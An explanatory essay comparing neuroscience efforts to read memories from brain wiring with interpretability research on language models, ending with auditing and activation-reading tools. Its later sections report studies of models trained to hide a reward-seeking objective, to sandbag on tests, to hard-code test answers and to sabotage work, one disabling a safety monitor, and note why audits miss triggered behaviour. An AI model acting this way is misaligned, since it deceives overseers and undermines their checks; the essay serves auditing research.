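It is hard to infer the sign of a connection between neurons, meaning whether it excites or inhibits. One of the worm's temperature-sensing neurons has the machinery to inhibit a particular neighbour, but it excites that neighbour because it also releases another chemical. A weight file records the sign of each weight directly.

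Attention is a partial exception. The weights alone do not determine how strongly "Jordan" will attend to "Michael" in a given sentence, because the model computes this from the sentence. But researchers can run the model on the sentence and measure the attention, which neuroscientists cannot do with a preserved brain.

### From flies to mice

Work on the fruit fly is more encouraging. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of an adult female's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and experts and volunteers corrected its mistakes. Other software predicted the main neurotransmitter that most of the neurons release, which helps researchers infer whether a connection excites or inhibits.

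Philip Shiu and colleagues used this map to simulate the entire brain, giving every neuron the same electrical properties. By activating the simulated neurons that sense sugar, they identified neurons that respond to sugar in real flies and help start feeding. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues fixed the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways, then trained the network to detect motion by adjusting the properties of its neurons and synapses. The trained network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

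Wiring works well in a fly and badly in a worm with a few hundred neurons, but the tests were different. Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response in every pair of neurons. Shiu's group mainly asked which neurons matter on a short route from tongue to muscle, and Lappalainen's group specified what their network should compute. A panellist at a 2025 meeting on decoding memories said that in flies, the senses are only a few connections away from most of the neurons that researchers study. A newer map of the taste system, covered in The Transmitter's *Fly taste connectome traces paths from sensation to action* (2026), gives researchers many testable hypotheses about feeding.

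None of these models contains a fly's memories. A taste for sugar and the ability to see motion are built in, so the wiring behind them is much the same in every fly. Learned memories differ from fly to fly, and those differences may be no larger than the errors in the wiring map.

Neuroscientists have mapped only a small piece of the mouse brain. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, roughly a five-hundredth of the brain. This piece contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. The map is unusual because the researchers had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same mouse while it watched videos. They could therefore compare what a neuron responds to with what it connects to.

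Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, even when they lie in different visual areas. With this rule and a recording of one neuron, a researcher could guess better than chance what its partners respond to. Without any recordings, the researcher could infer only that two connected neurons probably respond to similar things, not what those things are.

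### The synapses of an engram

The most relevant maps for memory show neurons known to have taken part in learning. In *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) labelled neurons that were active while mice learned from an unpleasant experience. About a week later, they reconstructed the connections between two regions of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1, in three dimensions.

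The sending side of a synapse is a small swelling called a bouton, and the receiving side is usually a small bump called a spine. Most boutons contact one spine, but some contact several. The labelled neurons had about the usual number of boutons, but more of these contacted several spines, so each neuron reached more partners. This happened whether or not the receiving neurons had been active during learning, which fits poorly with Hebb's proposal that connections strengthen specifically between neurons that are active together.

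Other work fits Hebb better. Learning increases both the number and the size of synapses between engram cells, according to a team at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science (IBS) whose work is described in Asia Business Daily's *IBS Identifies Synaptic Strengthening Between Engram Cells*. When the researchers blocked protein synthesis once, the synapses grew less, but part of the increase in number remained. The mice then recalled the memory poorly on their own, though artificial stimulation could still bring it back. This supports the 2015 explanation by Tomás Ryan's group that they could revive memories in amnesic mice because the pattern of connections had survived. The IBS finding and the work that fits Hebb less well can both be true if an active neuron gains connections of many kinds, including some to other engram cells.

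A 2026 study suggests that most synapses may not matter much to an established memory. Researchers put mice into artificial hibernation, a state of low temperature and low activity. WPI-IIIS's *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026), a statement from one of the institutes involved, reports that the hippocampus lost more than half its synapses and that firing rates fell by about 70 per cent. The mice still remembered as well as before. Large spines, which neuroscientists have long regarded as the mark of a strong and lasting memory, were as likely to disappear as small ones. The surviving synapses included clusters of engram synapses and those at boutons with several contacts, the structures that Uytiepo and colleagues had found.

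The researchers could test memory only while the mice were awake, and some of the lost spines may have returned by then. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite earlier work in which spines vanished from cold neurons and returned to the same places on warming. If the same thing happened here, some information about where to regrow the spines must have survived outside the spines themselves. Either way, a researcher who photographed a hibernating hippocampus and looked for the largest spines could have concluded that an intact memory was badly damaged.

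*Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention* (2026) and Uytiepo's study both narrow down where to look for a memory. A neuron with many multi-contact boutons probably took part in recent learning, but neither group could have told from the boutons whether the mouse had learned to fear a box, a tone or a smell. Both groups located part of an engram, and locating is the lowest of the five levels of understanding.

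### A prize with no winner

Aspirational Neuroscience, a community of researchers run by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, offers $100,000 to the first group to read a "non-trivial" memory from a static map of synapses. The Brain Preservation Foundation (2019) planned a less ambitious predecessor, with four awards of $25,000 a year for early research toward this goal. It compared a preserved brain to a time capsule that only 22nd-century neuroscience could open.

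The prize was still on offer in December 2025, when five specialists spoke on the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 227 Decoding Memories* (2025). One doubted that anyone could read a memory from a complete mouse connectome even if it existed. None of the 2026 studies described here meets the prize's terms, and *Decoding the Inactive Engram* (2026), a review from August of that year, still treats the whole task as an open question. As far as the published record shows, nobody has read a specific learned memory from a static map of any animal's brain.

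*Decoding the Inactive Engram* covers only simple associations, in which an animal links a cue to a response, because richer memories depend on so much context.

Some of the obstacles are practical. People have to find and correct the mistakes that software makes when it traces neurons, which the podcast's host calls a giant bottleneck. Brains also differ for reasons unrelated to memory, and one panellist argued that researchers must measure this variation before they can tell which differences reflect something learned. It is also unclear how precisely they need to measure each synapse. Knowing whether a synapse is large or small may be enough, but some work on the hippocampus suggests that they will need far more precision.

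Several panellists favoured starting with birdsong. A male zebra finch learns one song when young and repeats it for life, so researchers can record the song and compare it with whatever they read from the brain. According to a popular theory, neurons in a region called HVC form a chain, with each group triggering the next. If that is right and each link takes 10 milliseconds, someone who found a chain of 60 links could infer that the song lasts 0.6 seconds without ever hearing it. One panellist called this among the easiest targets but guessed that the chain does not exist. Another thought that even recovering the number and length of a song's syllables would be far from trivial.

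The Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence's *Research Group Circuits of Birdsong*, which maps birdsong circuits, writes that it is unclear how wiring encodes even the simplest learned behaviours. The maps are arriving faster. *A Zebra Finch Basal Ganglia, and an Afternoon*, a blog post by a connectomics researcher, describes a new map of 8,500 neurons and 20 million synapses from a single finch. Its makers put it online in a form that let the blogger read their preprint in the morning and have a first finding by evening.

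### Looking for facts in a model's weights

In language models, researchers can try the same task with every weight available. They also know which word each input pattern stands for and which word each output score belongs to. Even a complete connectome would not provide these labels.

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, made the most determined attempt to use these advantages. They studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, completes sentences such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. The model recalls the sport in three stages:

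1. The first two attention layers gather the parts of the name at its last word, "Jordan".
2. Five layers of neurons turn the combined name into a pattern of activations that includes the athlete's sport.
3. Attention heads in later layers copy the sport to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word.

The researchers could read the result of the second stage with a simple probe, but they could also read it without training one. They worked out how a single later attention head turns activations into scores for the three words, which gave them directions that identified the sport with 86 per cent accuracy. This is a modest case of getting meaning from weights, and it was possible because the model's outputs are labelled.

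They then tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how the five layers look up the sport. The layers can't simply add a fixed number of points for each first name and surname and count any total above some threshold as basketball. The totals for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would add up to the same number as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, so if both real players were above the threshold, at least one of the invented ones would be too. The neurons therefore have to respond to the combination of names.

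The researchers replaced the activation of one neuron at a time and measured the effect on several facts about Michael Jordan. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another. This counts against the simplest hypothesis, that some neurons fire only for "Michael" followed by "Jordan" and directly add everything the model knows about him, because the same neurons should then matter for every fact. The layers also depended on one another's results, so the lookup could not happen in a single step.

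The researchers next proposed that the early layers scramble each name into an arbitrary code, which later layers look up. If the early layers did nothing but scramble, they would respond to famous and unknown names alike, and their outputs would carry no information about the sport. But the early layers responded more strongly to known names, and probes for the sport became steadily more accurate across those layers. The strong version of the idea was therefore wrong. A weaker version might be partly right, but the researchers found it very hard to prove or disprove.

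One neuron did fire more for baseball players. It also fired for other text about sport, and part of its function was to amplify a signal that earlier layers had already produced.

### Why the attempt stalled

Nanda and colleagues concluded that there may be little structure to find in the weights. The fact that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help predict that George Brett plays baseball, so a model has to store the two facts separately. When facts follow a pattern, training can exploit it, and researchers can hope to recognise it in the weights. For arbitrary facts, many different arrangements of weights work equally well, and nothing favours an orderly one. The researchers also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of numbers. These networks were no easier to interpret, even though the researchers knew everything they had learned.

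Specifying one of three equally likely sports takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so specifying the sports of 1,500 athletes takes at least about 2,400 bits, or 300 bytes. No complete explanation of those facts can be much shorter than the list itself, so even a perfect method would produce a very long list rather than an insight. The five layers that store the facts have about 51,000 neurons and 262 million weights, and the same weights also store whatever else those layers learned.

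The researchers recommended treating the early layers as a black box that turns names into useful patterns and studying how later layers use those patterns. They took the result as evidence against the goal of explaining everything in a model. In a later comment, Nanda still considered the results fairly negative and thought the project had taken much longer than it should have.

### Following facts and failing to delete them

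Researchers have since made more progress on how models use facts than on how they store them. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced a model's neurons with a more readable substitute and traced how it named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", and when the researchers swapped them for features of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". They reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also works on one prompt at a time, so researchers have to think of a question before they can trace how the model answers it.

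Shone and Dunlap found in 2026 that the neurons behind a fact mostly stand for related concepts, which is more encouraging than the results from Pythia. But they studied a different model and started with facts they already had in mind.

In 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire came closer to examining the weights as a whole. They separated components of a model's weights that serve many inputs from those that serve only a few. Removing the second kind largely stopped the model from reciting memorised passages and left much of its logical reasoning intact, but damaged its arithmetic and recall of facts. The method roughly locates memorised material in the weights but doesn't reveal its content.

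Tests of "unlearning" provide a different kind of evidence that researchers can't read facts from weights. In unlearning, developers adjust a model's weights until it no longer reveals certain information, such as private data or instructions for weapons. Researchers then try to recover the information, because they can't check whether it is gone by reading the weights.

In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights. They retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested the models on others that nobody could guess from the first set. The models recovered 88 per cent of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so most of those facts must still have been in the weights.

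Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues recovered supposedly forgotten facts from models by rounding their weights, without teaching the models anything. Developers often round weights to save computer memory. If a weight is 0.52 and unlearning changes it to 0.54, rounding to the nearest tenth gives 0.5 in both cases and erases the change. Models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained on average 21 per cent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83 per cent after severe rounding.

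Editing a fact may leave the old one behind too. Nanda argues that ROME adds a new fact strong enough to override the original. Researchers recovered both the unlearned facts and the amnesic mice's memories by acting directly on the model or the brain.

Developers can be more confident that a model lacks a piece of knowledge if they keep that knowledge out of its training data. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about biological threats from the training data of several models. The models still lacked the knowledge after far more retraining than earlier safeguards had withstood. The evidence for its absence came from the training data and tests of behaviour, not from reading the weights. Neuroscientists have no comparable record of everything an animal has experienced.

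### What remains when the data are complete

Nobody can reliably calculate what a worm's neurons will do from its wiring, because some of the necessary data are missing. Language models do not have this problem, since anyone with the weights and the code can run the model and get its exact output. This also makes many facts about a model easy to obtain. For example, a researcher can find out whether it knows the capital of France by asking it. Similarly, if neuroscientists could run a complete and accurate copy of a mouse's brain, they could put the simulated mouse in a box and see whether it froze, and they might never need to read its synapses.

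Complete data have helped much less with examining a network's structure to list what it has learned. Researchers can find the layers involved and can sometimes work backwards from labelled outputs, but they have not read a large model's facts from its weights alone. This limitation matters most for knowledge that nobody thinks to ask about or that does not appear in the model's answers.

The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence from brains. *Fact Finding* was a single project in which four people studied one kind of fact, and they stopped partly because they thought other work would be more useful. Arbitrary facts may also be the hardest to read, because they have no pattern. Skills and procedures have more structure, which may be why people who want to win the prize are drawn to birdsong.

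One commenter on *Fact Finding* concluded from this that even if researchers can never read all the facts a dangerous capability relies on, they may be able to recognise the circuits that use those facts.

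## Tests on systems whose workings are already known

*Fact Finding* left open whether its methods had missed an orderly lookup in the model's weights or whether none existed. Memory researchers face the same uncertainty when they study mice. To check a method properly, researchers need a system that somebody already understands, with complete recordings and the freedom to interfere with any part. They have run such tests on a computer chip, on very small networks, and on language models in which colleagues had hidden something.

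### Donkey Kong as animal behaviour

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. The chip has 3,510 transistors, tiny switches that turn each other on and off. Another team had already photographed the circuits of several chips and worked out how every transistor connects to the others. Their map was accurate enough to run games in simulation, so Jonas and Kording could see the state of every transistor at every moment. They treated the first ten seconds of each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a behaviour, like those neuroscientists study in animals.

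An engineer explains this chip in layers. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores inside the chip). The part that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether their methods would lead towards this explanation.

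| Method | What it returned | What an engineer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", such as transistors that store a state | The chip has one physical type of transistor |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needs | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong preferences | The five they show have no direct role in setting the brightness |
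| Averaging activity over small regions | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are side effects of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences, but in Pitfall none from the accumulator to the registers | The accumulator does affect the registers |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

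To disable a transistor, the researchers forced it to stay on, then checked whether each game could still draw its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, for 1,560 it stopped all three games, for 200 it stopped two, and for the remaining 186 it stopped only one. A transistor that stops only Donkey Kong when disabled isn't necessarily specific to that game. It might help to carry the 1 when the chip adds two numbers, which Donkey Kong might need while starting up even if the other two games don't, and a fourth game might need it too.

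Jonas and Kording did quite well at locating and decoding, two of the five levels of understanding. The chip's wiring map even allowed a perfect simulation, which the worm's map did not. Yet a reader could not have learned from their results that the chip contains an adder.

Many neuroscientists disliked the comparison. Jonas told Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016) that some of his audience at a workshop accused him of attacking a straw man. In the same article, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains behave variably, have backup circuits and evolved over millions of years, whereas a small team designed the chip. A chip's software is also separate from its hardware, while learning changes a brain's connections.

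Variability and backup circuits are weak grounds for dismissing the study, because they make a brain harder to analyse than a chip. Researchers learn even less from a lesion if a second circuit takes over when the first is damaged. Sejnowski's objection about software is much stronger. The 6502 reads each game from memory and stores nothing about Donkey Kong in its transistors, so a search for transistors specific to the game was bound to fail. Brains and language models, by contrast, store what they learn in their connections, and researchers have found specialised parts in both, such as place cells in the brain and the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in a language model.

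Jonas and Kording acknowledge that better experiments were also available. The lesions would have been much easier to interpret if they had made the chip repeat a single operation, and they might have found an adder if they had looked for one. They ran standard analyses on a system they already understood and judged the output, rather than trying to work out how the chip functioned. The study is therefore good evidence that complete data and off-the-shelf analysis are not enough, but it does not show how far a determined team would get if it could choose every input, as researchers who study AI models can.

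### When many explanations fit

AI researchers can build a network to a known design, which lets them check interpretability methods against an exact answer. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so the programmer knows what each part of the network is for. But compiled weights are far tidier than trained ones, so a method could succeed on them and fail on a real model. InterpBench, a 2024 collection by Rohan Gupta and colleagues, is more realistic because its networks learn their weights through training, which pushes their internal steps to follow a chosen circuit.

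Scoring a method against a known answer assumes that only one answer is right. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. The main example has two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is on.

One common strategy is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. A circuit here is a part of the network that does the job when everything else is removed. Its error is

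1 − (inputs on which the circuit and the whole network agree) / (all inputs tested)

In this network, 85 circuits had an error of zero. The researchers looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 such explanations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which always give the same answer but take different intermediate steps. To test for an algorithm, researchers run it on two inputs, copy an intermediate value from one run into the other, and note the new answer. They then make the same swap in the network, using the neurons that supposedly hold that value. If the network's answer matches the algorithm's after every swap, the algorithm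 passes. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and both passed, with 159 different ways of matching their steps to neurons.

Widening the two layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit-based explanations from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which must fit many skills into the same neurons. But the last few layers of a larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

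Nobody can count the circuits in a language model this way, so the size of the problem there is unknown. The tools that researchers use on large models do show signs of it. Hu and colleagues cite work in which separately trained sparse autoencoders found different features, although the sets of features covered much the same space.

How much this matters depends on the level of understanding someone wants. An engineer who wants to change a model's answer can use any explanation that correctly predicts the effect of the change. But at the fifth level, someone who found one of the 85 circuits and showed that it was harmless would still have to examine the other 84.

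### Searching for a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one team trains a language model to have a secret objective or habit, and another team tries to discover it. The second team only has to name what was hidden, so its answer is easier to score than a full explanation. That answer is also closer to what a developer would want to know before releasing a model.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. The model secretly tried to get high scores from its reward model, the automatic scorer that developers use during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a version of the model acquired this aim. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 things that reward models supposedly favour, such as chocolate in recipes.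 Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal why.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. This is impressive, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success at this task in earlier work relied crucially on access to the training data. Finding the invented study in that data is close to finding the experimenter's notes. Searching the data is a legitimate way to investigate a model, and neuroscientists would envy it, but it gives little evidence about whether anyone can read the objective from the model itself.

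AI agents have since played the same game. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues reported that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved it 13 per cent of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent.

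Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained the strongest result for reading the model's internals. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction, so a description had to carry information about the activation. An agent with this tool could ask the model for an omelette recipe, notice that the recipe included chocolate, and then find descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known reward-model biases. Agents succeeded this way without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't help them.

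The descriptions often contain invented details, so the researchers trust recurring themes more than specific claims. The copy that writes the descriptions also started with the audited model's weights, so it already contained some information about the invented study. This would also be true when auditing a real model, but it means the tool may draw out information stored in the copy as well as what a particular activation contains. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* (2026) reports similar evidence from a different tool, the Jacobian lens, which brought up "reward" and "bias" in this model even on unrelated prompts.

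A method that works on one famous model may not work on others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and hard-coding the answers to software tests. They trained half of the models on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, got ten guesses per attempt.

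| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Much of their success came from a helper model that wrote many varied prompts; agents that operated the same tools themselves did no better than with chat alone. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on models with stronger training against confession.

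Some failures came from how the agents used the evidence. In models that hard-coded test answers, a sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and did not discover the hard-coding. Similarly, correctly reading the chip's clock signal did not lead to an explanation. The agents' use of evidence may improve quickly, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026 and a better investigator could learn more from the same clue.

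Auditors can also compare a model with an earlier version of itself. MATS, a research training programme, lists a method from May 2026 called Diff Mining, which identified more than a third of the biases planted in a set of models without probing for them specifically.

### Why a clean result proves less

All the models in these games had something to find, and the searchers could keep going until they found it. A developer has to consider that there may be nothing to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. An automated agent first generated about 2,100 test conversations. The human auditor then identified all five models correctly within two hours.

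The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid the evidence. The human found it by reading the most suspicious conversations. The game was fairly easy because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide; one disabled a safety monitor it had been asked to repair.

A game run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute was much harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some ability tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which the opposing team had added to mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, the auditors classified one model correctly. They flagged all three harmless models as underperforming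 and missed one of the two that were.

The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. A single worked example of a test question was enough to restore the underperforming models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the harmless ones too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. The auditors finished with two of the five right. They could remove the hidden behaviour more reliably than they could identify which models had it.

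The game involved only five models and one team of auditors, and the opposing team had set out to fool them. Still, it shows why finding a planted behaviour is easier than showing that a model has none. One clear example of sabotage is enough to prove that the behaviour exists, but a thousand conversations without sabotage can't rule it out, because it may need a trigger that none of them contained. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000, there is an 81 per cent chance that an audit of 2,100 conversations will include no misbehaviour.

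A clean audit is still some evidence. Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a hidden behaviour, and let *d* be the chance that the audit would find it. If the audit never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the probability becomes

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose *p* is 10 per cent. With the best tool in AuditBench, *d* is 0.58, and a clean result lowers the probability to about 4.5 per cent. On the hardest group of models in the same benchmark, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, so a clean result would lower the probability only to about 8 per cent.

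Even these figures are probably too favourable. Researchers can measure *d* only for behaviours they thought to plant, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviours planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces than those that emerge on their own. Repeating the audit also helps less than one might expect, because a second attempt with the same tools is likely to miss the same things.

Access to a model's internals could make a clean result more convincing, since stored knowledge may be visible even when nothing triggers the behaviour. The descriptions of activations that mentioned reward-model bias are the best evidence so far that this can work. However, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their tool on a later layer of the same model, the descriptions often mentioned individual habits but never the reward model behind them. An auditor who looked only at that layer would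 have seen no sign of the model's objective.

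## Reading the activations of deployed language models

In those auditing games, somebody had planted the behaviour and knew the answer, but nobody knows the answer when developers examine a model before releasing it. The developers' simplest tool is the probe, which is nearly the same as the classifiers that neuroscientists train on brain scans.

### Probes and brain-scan classifiers

A linear probe turns the activations *h*₁ to *h*ₙ at one point in a model into a single score:

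score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

Researchers look for a property, such as whether a sentence is true, by labeling a few hundred sentences, recording the activations for each, and having a computer choose the *w*s and *b* that best separate the true sentences from the false ones. Chadwick and colleagues used essentially the same method to guess which film clip a person was recalling, with voxels in place of activations and clips in place of sentences.

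The same limits on inference apply. If the false sentences happen to be shorter, the probe may have learned to detect length. Even a probe that has learned the right property may recover information that the model encodes but does not use, as Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Each probe also measures only the property that researchers chose beforehand.

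### Tracing a single answer

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a model gets from one prompt to one answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic's customers were using at the time. The method has five steps:

1. Train a more readable substitute for the model's neurons. Theirs had 30 million features, of which only a few are active at once.
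2. Run the prompt. Wherever the substitute's numbers differ from the real ones, add the difference back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. Copy the attention patterns from the original model.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and drop the small contributions.
4. Label the remaining features by reading text that activates them, and group related ones by hand.
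5. Suppress or activate a group in the original model and see whether the effects match the diagram.

When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed both a path through Texas and a shortcut. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Another graph showed the model planning a rhyme. After a line of verse ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model began the next line. Altering them at the line break changed the rhyme, but the same change at other positions had no effect. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

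Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels before running the interventions, which guards against fitting the interpretation to the results. However, some of the checks cannot fail, because the interventions guarantee that certain effects inside the model will match the graph. They therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's answers.

The graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and even then they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. For example, they took the model's attention patterns as given. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain those patterns.

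### Asking questions about an activation

Attribution graphs take practice to read. Activation oracles, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues presented in December 2025, answer questions in English instead. An oracle is a language model trained to accept another model's activation as if it were a word in its prompt. A researcher can ask, for instance, which language a passage is in or whether the activation represents the situation as a test.

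To train an oracle, researchers need activations for which they know the right answers. They can get these by instructing a model, for example, to steer the conversation towards quantum mechanics. They then ask the oracle about the conversation that follows. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles answer better if they are first trained to reconstruct text from activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and became wary of them. Rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers trained the oracles on a single narrow set of questions, so better-trained oracles may be more reliable. But a question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether a model had inferred that its user was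 Russian might say yes because that sounds plausible, without using any information from the activation.

### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, avoid the problem of leading questions because they use no questions. As in the auditing game, one copy of the model describes an activation and another reconstructs it from the description. Both copies first learn from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text. Training then favours descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions and penalises drifting too far from the original writing style.

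The researchers scored the reconstructions much as Randi and colleagues scored their simulated worm. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect match would score 1. The autoencoders scored 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. So fewer than 500 tokens of English can preserve well over half of the variation in an activation.

Nothing in this score requires the English to be true. The describing copy is a fluent language model, so it can infer things that the activation does not contain. Its style is also partly borrowed. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, notes that the summaries came from asking Opus 4.5 to imagine a model's thoughts, which helps to explain why the descriptions sound like an inner monologue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for several ways in which the text could mislead:

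| Possible problem | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The two copies share a private code | Paraphrase the text, shuffle its points or translate it into French | Reconstruction gets only slightly worse |
| The text misstates what the model read | Compare each claim with the input | Many claims are false, especially specific ones |
| Reconstruction does not depend on the true claims | Delete claims one at a time | Deleting true claims does more harm on average, but not reliably |
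| A claim is a one-off invention | See whether it recurs at nearby words | True claims recur more often |
| The model does not use what the text describes | Edit the text, turn it back into an activation, and watch the model's behaviour | Behaviour often changes as predicted |

False claims in the descriptions tend to be close to the truth. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims did not fall during training, so more training of the same kind may not help. Researchers can check claims about the input by comparing them with the input, but they have no transcript of the model's thoughts to check claims about what it was thinking.

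The editing test comes closest to checking such claims. The researchers took a description from the rabbit poem, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", and reconstructed activations from both versions. They then added the difference between the two, Δ, to the real activation, *h*:

new *h* = *h* + α |*h*| Δ / |Δ|

where α sets the strength. About half the time, the poem then ended in "mouse" or "house". The edit might simply have encouraged the model to say "mouse", though.

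A second experiment is harder to explain that way. Opus 4.6 saw a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked it for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the new wording did not include a number for it to give. But the original behaviour was fragile and apparently could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public service.

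### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues took a cheaper approach in July 2026. Their Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers calculated how small changes in the activations *h* at one layer affect the model's final activations *z*, at the same word and all later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 passages:

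*J* = average of ∂*z*/∂*h*

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*))

*W* is the model's own table for converting final activations into a score for each word or word piece in its vocabulary. "Norm" rescales the activations, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose an activation consists of the numbers 2 and 1. Averaged over many passages, each unit of the first number adds 2 points to the score for "spider" and nothing to the score for "ant", while each unit of the second takes 1 point from "spider" and adds 2 to "ant". "Spider" scores 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 and "ant" scores 1 × 2 = 2, so "spider" ranks first. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one passage.

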